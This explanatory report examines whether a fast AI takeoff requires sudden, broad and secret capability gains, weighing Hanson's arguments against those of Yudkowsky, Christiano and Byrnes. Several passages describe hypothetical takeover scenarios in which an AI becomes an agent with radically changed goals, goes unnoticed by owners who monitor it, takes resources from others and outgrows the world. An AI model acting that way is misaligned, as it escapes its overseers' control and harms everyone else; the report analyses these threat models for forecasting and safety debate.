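# Does a Fast AI Takeoff Require Sudden, Broad and Secret Capability Gains?

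## What a fast takeoff is and what the three requirements mean

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how long it would last, whether anyone would see it coming, and whether it could leave one company or government more powerful than everyone else. *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay in Quillette by the economist Robin Hanson, discusses the most extreme version, in which an AI system sets out to improve itself, finds a far faster way of doing so than any earlier method, and outgrows the rest of the world. Hanson replied that three kinds of technology are each rare, and that a technology of all three kinds is rarer still: "Very lumpy tech advances, techs that broadly improve abilities," and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for a long time.

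"Lumpy" is his word for progress that comes in one large step. Suppose chess programs gain 50 rating points a year, and then a new program gains 800 at once. That gain equals sixteen years of progress at the old rate, and most people would call it a discontinuity. But the advance is narrow if the program improves only at chess. Breadth is the number of abilities that one advance improves. A training method that made one system better at chess, chemistry, programming and persuasion would be broad, whether the improvement was large or small.

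Secrecy means keeping an advance, or even its existence, from rivals, governments and the public. Hanson's condition is demanding because the secret has to last and stay inside a single project. It is easy to confuse with the gains themselves staying in one project. If a rival knew exactly what the leading project had done but lacked the computer chips to copy it, the gains would stay with the leader although nothing was secret.

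### Where the debate began

The idea of a runaway AI goes back to Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The loop, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, is now usually called recursive self-improvement. Good's reasoning leaves open how long each turn of the loop takes and who ends up owning the machines.

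A long exchange in late 2008 between Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, centred on those two questions. The institute later collected their blog posts in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that asks a venture capitalist for money. It has found a set of tools that can improve one another. It plans to use them to improve each other rapidly, keep the main results to itself, and cut its costs so far that it can dominate most industries. The 2023 requirements are already recognisable in this plan, which involves sudden progress, broadly useful tools and secrecy. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance, and why a self-improving AI should be any more believable. Yudkowsky answered that an AI able to redesign its own thinking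 would differ in kind from every earlier set of tools, because human inventors had never been able to redesign their brains.

"Foom" was their word for the AI version of the UberTool plan, a fast takeoff confined to one initially small system or project that ends up more powerful than the rest of the world together. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a general speeding-up of the economy. When he and Hanson debated in person in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street, the motion asked whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would come to dominate a larger share of their world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Its only reference to speed was the word "soon". Hanson granted that growth might be very quick on a world scale. "The issue is," he said, "how local will it be?" The audience favoured Yudkowsky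 by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the subject much of its present vocabulary in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, including the best-known scale of takeoff speeds.

### Measuring the speed

People who argue about takeoff speed often mean different things by it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat the speed of capability gain as one of three main points on which AI forecasters disagree. They conclude that differing definitions explain some of the disagreement, but much of it remains even among people who use the same definitions and data.

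Bostrom measures by the clock. His clock starts when a machine reaches roughly human-level general intelligence and stops at strong superintelligence, an intellect vastly greater than that of all living people combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, set out the model behind these bands in *Superintelligence 6* (2014):

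rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The equation is true by definition, so the speed of takeoff depends on how these two quantities change. Bostrom expected effort to rise as human-level AI attracted money and attention, and to rise faster after the "crossover", his term for the point at which the system does most of the work of improving itself. If effort is then proportional to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time and no sudden jump. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but he could not rule out a slow one. Grace thought the chapter's case for a fast takeoff was weak.

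Few people now reserve "fast" for takeoffs that last minutes or days. In this report, a fast takeoff is one that lasts months or a few years at most, with or without a sudden jump in capabilities. This definition covers Bostrom's fast category and the shorter part of his moderate one.

Measuring a takeoff from the moment AI reaches human level requires a clear starting point, which may not exist. Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), which catalogues the competing definitions, includes an objection from the researcher Tobias Baumann that AI will probably surpass people in some domains well before others, so it may never reach "human level" at a single moment. Baumann would rather track how quickly autonomous AI systems come to account for a larger share of the world's economic activity.

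The AI researcher Paul Christiano also defines takeoff speed by economic growth. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. If the shorter doubling comes first, the takeoff is fast. An economy that grows 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, while doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. In a slow takeoff, the world would therefore go through a period of very strange growth that still looks survivable before growth becomes explosive.

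Past economic growth has mostly passed this test. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* searched estimates of world output for any doubling that happened before output had first doubled over a period four times as long. It found one apparent case between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in 1,000 years without having previously doubled in 4,000. It also found a less certain case around the beginning of agriculture, for which records are sparse. The industrial revolution was not one of the cases, so it was slow by Christiano's standard.

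The word "slow" can mislead badly. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* recalls people who took Christiano's "slow" as reassurance, when he meant something like the industrial revolution at a hundred times the speed. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* makes the same point with a small model. The model assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that total output is AI output plus human output, and that AI output triples every year. If human output is fixed at 1 and AI catches up in year 0, the totals are as follows.

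| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| −3 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| −2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| −1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles between year −4 and year 0, and a little ordinary growth in human output is enough to complete the doubling. The first one-year doubling comes only after that, so this is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. Yet three years before the first one-year doubling, AI has added only a few per cent to the economy.

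Economic output may also be a late signal. One participant in the discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that the modern growth explosion first became visible around 1700, after the point of no return had passed. If AI follows the same pattern, the outcome could be settled before the growth figures look unusual.

### Speed, continuity and locality

Christiano opens his article by contrasting "fast takeoff", a breakthrough within a small group, with a continuous acceleration spread more widely. This contrast combines three separate questions: how long the takeoff lasts, whether it includes a jump, and whether one project gets all the gains.

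Speed is the first of these. Continuity describes the shape of the path. Barnett takes his definition from Grace, who counts a discontinuity when one advance pushes some measure of progress well above its past trend, and who measures the jump in years of progress at the old rate. A takeoff is continuous if it roughly follows the extrapolated trend. Barnett admits that continuity therefore depends partly on which trend one extrapolates. Someone who extrapolated the progress of the 1700s would have badly underestimated the 1800s, even if no single year of the industrial revolution contained a jump. Locality is the degree to which the gains stay with one project rather than spreading to others.

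Three invented cases show how the questions come apart.

In a fast and continuous takeoff, six companies might release new models every few weeks. Each model is a little better at AI research than the one before and speeds up development of the next, and no release surprises anyone who has followed the trend. Eighteen months after the first human-level system, all six companies have systems far beyond any human team, and the weakest is about a month behind the strongest.

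A takeoff can be discontinuous and still slow. For example, a university group might publish a new learning method that takes AI overnight from a mediocre assistant to a capable scientist, a gain that would have taken fifteen years at the old pace. If every further improvement then needed new factories and long physical experiments, superintelligence might not arrive for another forty years.

In a fast and local takeoff, one laboratory has a system that can do most AI research, and it stops releasing models. It uses every improvement to build the next system and keeps its methods from competitors, who still rely mainly on human researchers. Within a year, the laboratory can outdo the rest of the world combined. This scenario is called foom, and the laboratory's records might still show capabilities rising smoothly throughout.

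Positions in the debate mix the answers in similar ways. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, sorts three well-known views and a sceptical one. In the table, "explosion" means that AI speeds up AI progress until progress becomes almost vertical, and "jump" means a sudden gain around human level from some cause other than self-improvement.

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
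|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Jump | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth afterwards | Ever-shorter doublings, with no significant steps on the way | Ever-shorter doublings, with full doublings of about a year on the way | Doubles in weeks to months | Doubles in years or longer |
| Many comparable systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hanson is known as a critic of foom. In his column, he objects to the idea of a sudden jump in capability and a single winner, but he accepts growth far faster than today's. Yudkowsky reports that Hanson's earlier work on an economy run by software copies of human brains has world output doubling in a matter of months.

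The three questions are separate, but the answer to one can change the odds of another. If there is a jump, one project will presumably make it first and lead at least for a while. In 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky both accepted that a shorter takeoff is more likely to be local if all other speeds stay the same. That condition matters to Hanson because a year is a long time if the surrounding economy doubles every month, and a burst of progress that everyone shares gives nobody a lead. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* likewise allows for an intelligence explosion in which all projects accelerate together and none pulls ahead.

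### Necessary for what?

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome cannot happen without it. Oxygen is necessary for an ordinary wood fire. Most campfires are lit with a match, but a match is not necessary, because lightning can also start a fire. One possible way to reach the outcome without the condition, even an unlikely one, is enough to refute a claim that the condition is necessary. An outcome also cannot be more probable than a condition it requires. If a fast takeoff requires a long-kept secret, it is at most as probable as such a secret. If it can happen without one, the rarity of long-kept secrets does not limit its probability in this way, though that rarity may still count as evidence about how likely a fast takeoff is.

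The question of whether a fast takeoff needs a sudden, broad and secret advance is therefore incomplete, because each requirement might be necessary for speed, for surprise, or for one project's dominance. For example, someone could consistently believe that a project can't leave any rival behind without secrecy, and also that AI could go from human level to superintelligence within a year in full public view.

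Speed is the simplest of the three outcomes: it is how long the takeoff lasts, in months or years. Surprise depends on who is watching. A laboratory's staff may see steady weekly gains, while outsiders, who see only what the laboratory releases, see all of those gains in a single day. Secrecy can therefore make the same progress look continuous to the staff and discontinuous to outsiders.

Dominance means what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to dominate everyone else. The faster progress is, the larger the gap in capability that a given lead in time produces. Suppose two projects follow the same path six months apart. If ability, on some suitable scale, doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. This arithmetic doesn't show whether a factor of 64 would be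 enough to dominate the world, or whether the rival would stay six months behind.

Hanson presents lumpiness, breadth and secrecy as requirements for this last outcome, in which a single system leaves everyone else behind. He does not present them as requirements for speed alone, since he expects change to be "mostly gradual (albeit rapid)".

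## Hanson's argument that the three together are improbable

Hanson and most people who worry about AI disagree mainly about where the gains will end up. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* (2018), he wrote that the main reason he could see for expecting the gains to centre on one system was that AI progress might arrive in unusually few, unusually large packages. A team that found one could jump far ahead of the others. Much of his argument is therefore about how large innovations usually are.

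### The scenario Hanson argues against

In 2017 Hanson described a typical foom. A small team starts with a single AI system, and their resources and abilities are tiny on a global scale. The team finds one big innovation in the system's architecture, by which Hanson means any discrete change with big consequences, and performance improves greatly. The team and its better AI then quickly find several related innovations, which improve the system further. Hanson also allows that the system might instead cross a natural size threshold, beyond which a larger system has abilities out of all proportion to its extra size.

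Meanwhile everyone else, including the other AI teams, improves much less. Once the team has built all its innovations into the system, the system outperforms the rest of the world on at least one key task. That task might be theft, meaning taking resources from others while stopping them from doing the same, or innovation, meaning improving its own abilities across a wide range of mental tasks. Either way, its resources grow until it is more powerful than the rest of the world economy. All of this happens within hours to months. Hanson's closest historical comparison is the first team to make an atomic bomb, if that team had also had the resources to take over the world with it.

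Besides smart machines and fast growth, the scenario therefore needs a team that starts out small to quickly become better at improving its own system than all other teams combined. Hanson had raised the same difficulty in 2014 in response to Bostrom's book. He asked what would let one small project innovate so much faster than the rest of the world, which is already innovating as hard as it can. If good software makes it easier to write better software, everyone who has good software benefits. A project can keep that benefit to itself by hiding its work, but then it can't sell its innovations to fund its growth.

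All three requirements appear in this story. The jump is the large innovation at the start, and secrecy explains why the other teams improve so little in the meantime. Breadth is less clearly necessary. A system that takes over by out-innovating the world has to be good at many things, but one that was superhuman only at breaking into computers and moving money might not need such broad abilities. The scenario in Hanson's Quillette essay excludes such a specialist, because the new method of self-improvement works "across a very wide range of tasks" and over many orders of magnitude of gain, according to the passage quoted in Arjun Panickssery's linkpost to the essay (2023).

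The same passage adds three further assumptions:

- The AI becomes an agent that acts generally to achieve its own goals, where before it was a tool that others controlled.
- Those goals change radically while it grows.
- Its owners, who heavily test and monitor a very profitable product, do not notice.

Hanson had named another condition a month earlier, in the blog post *AI Risk Again* (2023). A system that has suddenly become enormous would also have to be extremely good at coordinating its own parts. He puts the probability of the whole scenario at "much less than one percent".

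That figure covers more than the three requirements, because Hanson is estimating the probability of a story in which an AI escapes its owners' control and threatens humanity. A company could also come to dominate the world with an AI that obeyed it throughout. That scenario doesn't require the AI's goals to change or its owners to fail to notice, so its probability could be higher than Hanson's figure.

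### Evidence that innovation comes in small pieces

Hanson prefers citation data. Researchers cite important papers more than minor ones, so if a field advanced through a few giant discoveries, a few papers should have an unusually large share of its citations. The 2018 post relies on a *Science* article reporting that citation counts follow the same curve in most disciplines, once one divides each paper's count by the average for its discipline and year. Suppose the average biology paper gets 30 citations and the average mathematics paper gets 5. Then a biology paper with 150 citations and a mathematics paper with 25 both have five times their field's average, and about the same fraction of papers in each field reach that level.

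Citation counts are roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. Citations are spread unequally, but a handful of papers does not receive most of them. If the standard deviation of the logarithms is 1.1, for example, the top 1% of papers receive about 11% of all citations and the top 10% receive about 43%. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, Hanson pointed out that even mathematics follows the usual pattern, despite its reputation for a few deep and powerful results.

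Citations are an imperfect measure of the size of an advance. Hanson noted that the pattern could be an artefact of researchers citing papers according to their rank within a field. The best paper would then get the same share of citations whether it was slightly better than the next or a hundred times better. He thought this unlikely and asked for evidence. Some readers of the post objected that companies and armies keep their most valuable research out of journals.

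A comment about the first nuclear bomb raised the most serious problem. The bomb combined many separate improvements, none of which produced any explosive yield by itself, but together they raised the maximum yield from zero to 22 kilotons of TNT. A citation count of that research might have shown many contributions of ordinary size, even though the capability that mattered appeared all at once. So citations are better evidence about the size of ideas than about the size of jumps in what a machine can do.

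Hanson's example of the locomotive avoids this problem because it concerns the performance of actual machines. In the interview he recalled a record of the best locomotive at each date from about 1800, measured by speed or energy efficiency. The biggest jumps in that record make up a small fraction of the total improvement. He explained that a big idea usually needs many small insights before it works well, and that people find those insights one at a time, which spreads the gains over years. In 2014 he had compared the belief in a single inventor of superintelligence to the belief, in the year 1000, that a blacksmith could forge "industry" by himself. Industry turned out to need thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

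In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), Hanson also accepts that change is often lumpy within a narrow technology, but argues that these jumps add up to smoother change over a wider area. If a field consists of a hundred equally important skills, a breakthrough that doubles performance at one of them raises the average by only 1%. "Mental tasks" is a wider category than "energy" or "transport", so a breakthrough that transformed all mental tasks would have to be bigger than one that transformed all of energy. This averaging works only if most advances affect a few skills each. Hanson thinks they do, because he sees intelligence as a large collection of tools, none of them fully general. If one training method could improve a hundred skills at once, averaging across skills would not smooth out the jump.

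Yudkowsky thought that the board game Go had already produced a counterexample. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, discarded everything humans had learned about Go and still played better than its predecessors. Yudkowsky also stressed how quickly it had become so strong. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about Go programs in general in *The Problem*, an introduction to the danger of AI from Yudkowsky's institute. They write that within a year, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

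Hanson replied that one large earthquake should barely change our estimate of how large earthquakes usually are. In 2019 he agreed that AlphaGo, the earlier program, looked like a lump, but he thought it was in line with the lumps of the previous seventy years of computing. His reply is most convincing where the record is long, as it is for earthquakes. The history of machine learning is much shorter, so a single extreme case should count for more there.

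Yudkowsky had also asked what would change Hanson's mind, short of the world ending. Hanson answered in the 2018 post that it would take two big lumps in a row, or citations clearly more unequally distributed in recent machine learning than in other fields. A year later he added examples of single innovations that had greatly improved a system's performance, and evidence of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates.

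*AI Risk Again* accepts that the emergence of humans, farming and industry may each have come from one very large underlying innovation, but Hanson notes that these were the three biggest in history. He adds that large parts of the world grew together each time, and that no tiny part suddenly exterminated the rest. One critic disputed this, arguing that each change began with a small group. His rough figures were a few thousand individuals in East Africa for humans, at most a million people in Mesopotamia for farming, and a few million in Britain for industry. The critic is right that a small group's descendants or methods can take over the world. But these takeovers took many generations, and farming and industry spread partly because other people copied them, so they are weak precedents for a takeover within months by a project that nobody can copy.

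AI could also become concentrated in a few hands without large innovations. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson distinguishes lumps in innovation from lumps in tasks. A task is lumpy if one big system does a whole range of work much more efficiently than many specialised ones could. If AI tasks are lumpy, a few suppliers could end up with most of the market even if every improvement was small. Hanson doubts this and compares the fear to Marx's prediction that capitalism would end in a few giant firms. Economists have since found that smaller firms tend to be more efficient unless there is a specific reason to be large. Software fits his view less well, since a few products dominate operating systems, web browsers and search. But a firm with a large share of a market is still far from being more powerful than the rest of the world combined.

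### Multiplying the three probabilities

For any single advance, the probability that it meets all three requirements is:

P(all three) = P(jump) × P(broad, given a jump) × P(secret, given a jump that is broad)

The formula holds whether or not the requirements are related, because the second and third terms already account for any connection. Hanson gives no figures for the three terms, so the numbers in this table are invented.

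| Assumption | Jump | Broad, given a jump | Secret, given both | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three are independent | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| A jump makes the other two likely | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0125 |
| A jump makes breadth likely, and the two together make secrecy harder | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0005 |

In the first row, one advance in 2,000 meets all three requirements. In the second row, one in 80 does, 25 times as many, even though jumps are equally rare in both.

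This difference strengthens an objection that Vasco Grilo, a reader, made under Panickssery's post about a week after the essay appeared. Grilo wrote that the first two requirements look "quite correlated", because an AI that could improve itself would make fast progress, and perhaps lumpy progress. The step from fast to lumpy is doubtful, since a system could improve itself quickly through many small changes. But the general point is sound, because multiplying three small probabilities as if they were independent can give a result that is far too low.

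Hanson did not do that. He wrote only that technologies that meet all three criteria are rarer still. A combination can never be more common than its rarest part, however closely the parts are related. Even if every jump were also broad and secret, the probability in this example would be 0.05. Correlation therefore does not refute Hanson's statement, but it does affect how much rarer the combination is, and a confident dismissal of foom depends on that.

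The third row of the table shows that a connection can also support Hanson's argument. A sudden advance that improved everything would be extremely valuable, so rivals and governments would try harder to steal or copy it. If that makes secrecy one-fifth as likely as it would be under independence, it exactly cancels a fivefold increase in the probability of breadth. But an AI that was suddenly better at everything might also be better at keeping secrets. We can't tell from the table which effect is stronger.

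The number of chances also matters. Hanson claims that technologies meeting all three requirements are rare, but foom would need only one, and a rare type of technology can still be quite likely to appear once in a long enough series. Suppose the development of AI includes fifty major advances, each with the same independent chance of meeting all three requirements. The probability that at least one does so is about 2.5% if each has a chance of 0.0005, and about 47% if each has a chance of 0.0125. Fifty is as arbitrary as the other numbers, and Hanson would probably say that most advances in AI are too small to count as chances.

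Hanson's further assumptions lower the result again. We can start from the less favourable figure of 0.0125 for a single advance, then assume a 50 per cent chance that the AI becomes an independent agent, a 50 per cent chance that its goals then change radically, and a 30 per cent chance that its owners fail to notice. The product is just under 0.001, or about 0.1 per cent. Hanson could therefore concede a strong correlation between jumps, breadth and secrecy and still reach "much less than one percent" for the full scenario, provided that there are few such advances and the later assumptions are as doubtful as he thinks.

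### Can past trends limit something new?

Hanson bases these probabilities on history. *AI Risk Again* also uses history to estimate the speed of the next economic transition. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years. If the pattern of earlier transitions continues, Hanson expects a new one within the next few centuries. It would last roughly a decade, after which the economy might double every few months or faster. He thinks a decade is plenty of time for owners to discover through ordinary testing that their AI systems are not doing what they want.

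Liron Shapira, who counts himself in Yudkowsky's camp, replied within days in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023). He wrote that he could see the trend but not the rule that allowed Hanson to extend it to AI. His example is a 100-megaton nuclear bomb that the United States accidentally drops on New York. To find out whether it would kill everyone on Earth, one would work out the effects of the blast and of losing a region 300 miles wide. Nobody would object that the bomb does its damage in minutes while economic transitions have always taken years. That trend is obviously irrelevant, but Shapira argues that we know this only because we have already thought about how bombs work. If so, the conclusion comes from causal reasoning, and the trend adds support only where it happens to agree.

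Shapira had complained that rates taken from historical trends were arbitrary. Hanson replied in the comments, "but you offer no other basis for estimating such rates." An appeal to uncertainty shows only that a fast, local explosion is logically possible, which Hanson had never denied. He thought that possibility alone could not support a scenario that also needed several other unlikely assumptions.

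Shapira believes that some fairly simple AI designs could plan effective ways to bring about almost any outcome, and he asked why the path from today's systems to the first such design should be long. He wrote that computer science, unlike historical trends, can reveal facts of this kind about an unprecedented future. But even if such designs exist, that doesn't settle the matters that Hanson's three requirements concern: how quickly anyone will find one, how large the last step will be, and whether one project will get there well ahead of the others.

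A commenter on Shapira's post identified another gap. Several of his replies relied on powers that an AI would have only after it had pulled far ahead. He argued, for example, that a superintelligence could build its own economy from scratch and so would not need the world's cooperation. Such powers can't explain how the AI got ahead or why its owners let it happen.

Hanson predicts the length of a fourth transition from only three earlier ones, so the range of uncertainty should be wide even if the pattern is real. His conclusion also depends on what AI is compared with. AI could belong with locomotives, nuclear weapons or the origin of humans, and Hanson himself has named the last two as exceptions to the usual pattern.

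Physicists can predict a bomb's explosion without consulting economic history because they have measured how much energy the bomb releases and what that energy does. To improve on historical trends in the same way, a prediction about AI would need measurements of how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next and how quickly rivals catch up. Shapira had no such measurements in 2023. Without them, past frequencies are a reasonable starting point, but they justify much less confidence than "much less than one percent" implies.

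### His forecasts of when AI would arrive

Hanson has used the same reasoning to forecast when human-level AI will arrive, and those forecasts can be compared with events. In 2012 he asked AI researchers with about twenty years' experience how far their field had come towards human-level ability in that time. The typical answer was 5 to 10% of the way, with no noticeable acceleration. At a constant pace, the rest would take between 180 and 380 years.

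When Hanson spoke to AI Impacts in 2019, he still expected human-level AI to take at least a century, and possibly several. He thought the AI boom of the time resembled earlier ones, when people had also been very impressed by demonstrations. He also argued that human-level AI is less likely to arrive surprisingly early if it depends on many small innovations than if it depends on one large one. If it depended on a single discovery with an average wait of two hundred years, it would have a 1 in 200 chance of arriving in any given year, or about 5% over the eleven years from 2019 to 2030. If it depended on a very large number of small advances, the wait might be 10% shorter or longer, and the chance of arrival by 2030 would be practically zero.

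Hanson reconsidered the question in *Foom Update* (May 2022), after some people urged him to change his mind because of new AI systems. He agreed that the systems were impressive across a wide range of tasks. But he wrote that they had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement", that their values were simple and separate from the rest of the system, and that the best of them were not much better than the second and third best. He took this as only weak evidence against foom, because he thought AI with abilities beyond those of human brains was "still a long way off".

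His dates now look far too late. According to the 80,000 Hours episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, many experts suddenly began to predict in early 2026 that an intelligence explosion was imminent. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says he expects superintelligence by 2030. But he also argues that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive, and that it is "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. Full human-level AI has therefore not arrived, and Hanson's forecast has not yet failed. But few people who follow the field closely would now defend a wait of a century.

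A forecast of this kind depends on the distance to human-level AI, the average pace of progress, and how unevenly progress arrives. Hanson's 2012 calculation assumed that the pace would stay roughly constant, but it has increased, partly because computing power has grown. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites data from the research group Epoch AI in which the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. Faster progress in many modest steps can bring human-level AI forward by a century without any single large jump. The earlier 80,000 Hours episode describes recent progress this way, with AI "gradually but relentlessly" becoming a bit more useful every month. If that is right, Hanson's date was far off, but he was right that progress would come in many modest steps.

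Hanson's error about the pace of AI progress still weakens his three-part argument, because his forecast and the argument both assume that the future of AI will resemble the past of AI and of technology in general. That assumption led him to say in a 2019 interview that "we're not almost there". It could also lead him to be wrong about the size of jumps, although the evidence on pace and on jumps has to be judged separately. He said in the same interview that past experience is a guide only while the problems, tools, people and incentives remain similar. His evidence on the size of innovations comes almost entirely from a world in which people did the research. If AI systems take over much of that work, his condition no longer clearly holds.

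## The argument that one discovery could supply all three

Suppose that a single discovery would make AI suddenly better at almost everything, and that hardly anyone would notice until it had happened. That discovery would meet all three of Hanson's requirements. In the formula from the previous section, the probabilities of breadth and secrecy, given a jump, would both be close to 1, so all three together would be about as likely as the jump alone.

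Yudkowsky defended a view of this kind against Hanson in 2008. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work like the human brain, revived it in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), when most of his colleagues thought large language models had made it obsolete. In explaining the jump, Yudkowsky emphasised AI that improves itself, whereas Byrnes thinks the decisive step would come before any self-improvement.

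### When improvements pay for further improvements

In 2008 Yudkowsky asked how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. One of his examples is an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. A programmer can run the compiler on its own code, and the faster compiler can then search for a few more speed-ups in the same time. Suppose the first round makes it 20% faster, and each later round adds a fifth of what the round before added. The total gain goes from 20% to 24%, then to 24.8%, and never passes 25%.

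More generally, if each unit of improvement leads to k further units, and k is below 1, then:

total improvement = first improvement × (1 + k + k² + …) = first improvement / (1 − k)

For the compiler, k is 0.2, so self-improvement adds only a quarter to the first gain. If k were 0.9, the total gain would be ten times the first, and if k were 0.99, a hundred times. If k were 1 or more, the total would grow without limit.

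EURISKO, written by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat in the 1980s, could change more of itself than a compiler can. It used rules of thumb, including rules for changing its rules, and became champion at the war game Traveller without ever having played a human. Then it stopped improving, even with Lenat's help. Yudkowsky thought this was because EURISKO changed itself blindly or by simple recipes, without the abstract understanding that guides a human designer. He thought an AI with that understanding might raise k above 1.

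Hanson objected that people already use tools to make better tools. Yudkowsky had guessed that a computer gives its user an advantage of about 10%, and Hanson asked whether he really believed a modern office worker had only that much advantage over one from the 1950s. Yudkowsky replied that he meant only the part of the benefit that goes into making still better tools. That is the right quantity, but neither of them had measured it.

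Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942. Each uranium atom that splits in a reactor releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The reaction grows if k, the ratio of each generation of neutrons to the last, is above 1, and dies away if k is below 1. Fermi's team raised k to about 1.0006, and the reaction then doubled every two minutes. When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated takeoff speeds in 2021, Yudkowsky pointed out that a reactor just short of the threshold had existed an hour earlier. Such a forerunner can be very close to the final design and still achieve almost nothing. Christiano, by contrast, expects a slightly worse version of a powerful AI to be nearly as useful as the final one.

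A threshold can therefore turn a small change in design into an enormous change in results, which is Hanson's jump. How fast the gains grow depends on how long each round takes. If k is 1.1, each round adds 10% more than the last, and the gain per round doubles after about seven rounds. That doubling takes about a week if each round lasts a day, or about seven years if each round lasts a year.

A threshold also does not have to surprise the people who build the machine. Fermi's team took measurements as the pile grew and worked out in advance when it would become critical. An AI company could likewise track how much its systems speed up its research, while outsiders without those measurements might have no warning.

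### The step from apes to humans

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats human evolution as evidence about the returns on investment in intelligence. Human brains are three to four times as large as chimpanzee brains, and the two lineages separated only some six or seven million years ago. Natural selection had no foresight, and its methods did not improve over that period. Yudkowsky argues that if each gain in intelligence had needed many times more mutations than the one before, progress should have slowed almost to a halt well before modern humans appeared. It did not, so returns probably were not falling steeply over this range of intelligence.

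The gains were also broad. Brains that evolved for finding food and dealing with other people on the savannah could also do algebra and design rockets. In Yudkowsky's view, a modest change to a general-purpose brain produced abilities that nobody could have predicted from the change.

Hanson explained the same history differently in his 2019 interview with AI Impacts. He said that human and chimpanzee brains contain "pretty much the same stuff" even in fine detail, and he thinks that a human who grew up without culture would not be much more capable than a chimpanzee. In his account, humans crossed a threshold when they became able to pass discoveries on, so that each generation could start from what the last had learned. This took several modest improvements combined, such as watching others closely, mapping their movements onto one's own, controlling the hands more precisely and making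 more distinct sounds.

Hanson therefore accepts that small changes in the brain had huge consequences, but he disagrees with Yudkowsky about what crossing the threshold made possible. Yudkowsky thinks it produced a much better individual thinker, while Hanson thinks it allowed a population to accumulate knowledge.

The timing of human history fits Hanson's account better. People with brains about as large as ours lived some 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. On the other side, Byrnes points to Nicaraguan Sign Language, whose grammar deaf children created among themselves with no grammatical language to learn from.

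Brain anatomy probably won't settle the question. Hanson has said that important differences in architecture would influence him, but the architecture would also stay the same if a general learning algorithm simply grew larger. One of Byrnes's readers suggested that rat brains might already contain all the fundamental ideas. In that case, evolution would have spent the remaining time on problems a programmer can skip, such as blood supply and brain cancer.

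AI allows a cleaner test, because researchers can change the learning method, keep the training data the same, and see whether abilities in unrelated fields jump at the same time. Yudkowsky's view implies that some change in method should produce such a jump, while Hanson's implies that most improvement should come from a growing stock of knowledge and specialised tools.

Hanson's account also makes the human precedent less alarming. An AI that learns from the internet starts with much of what human culture has accumulated, so it cannot gain that advantage again. Copies of an AI might share what they learn much faster than people can, which could be a new threshold of the kind Hanson describes. But that would favour large populations of AI systems over a single machine.

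On either reading, the comparison is weakest as evidence for locality, because chimpanzees had no way to copy the human brain, whereas AI projects can copy one another's methods.

### Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm

Byrnes thinks language models will never reach superintelligence, however much developers enlarge or refine them. He expects it to come from a different, fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has found yet. As evidence that such an algorithm exists, he points to the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which consists of about 100 million similar units with roughly six layers each. He thinks the whole cortex is more or less one general learning algorithm that starts out random. He argues that its design can't be hopelessly complicated because it has to fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes that also encodes the rest of the body.

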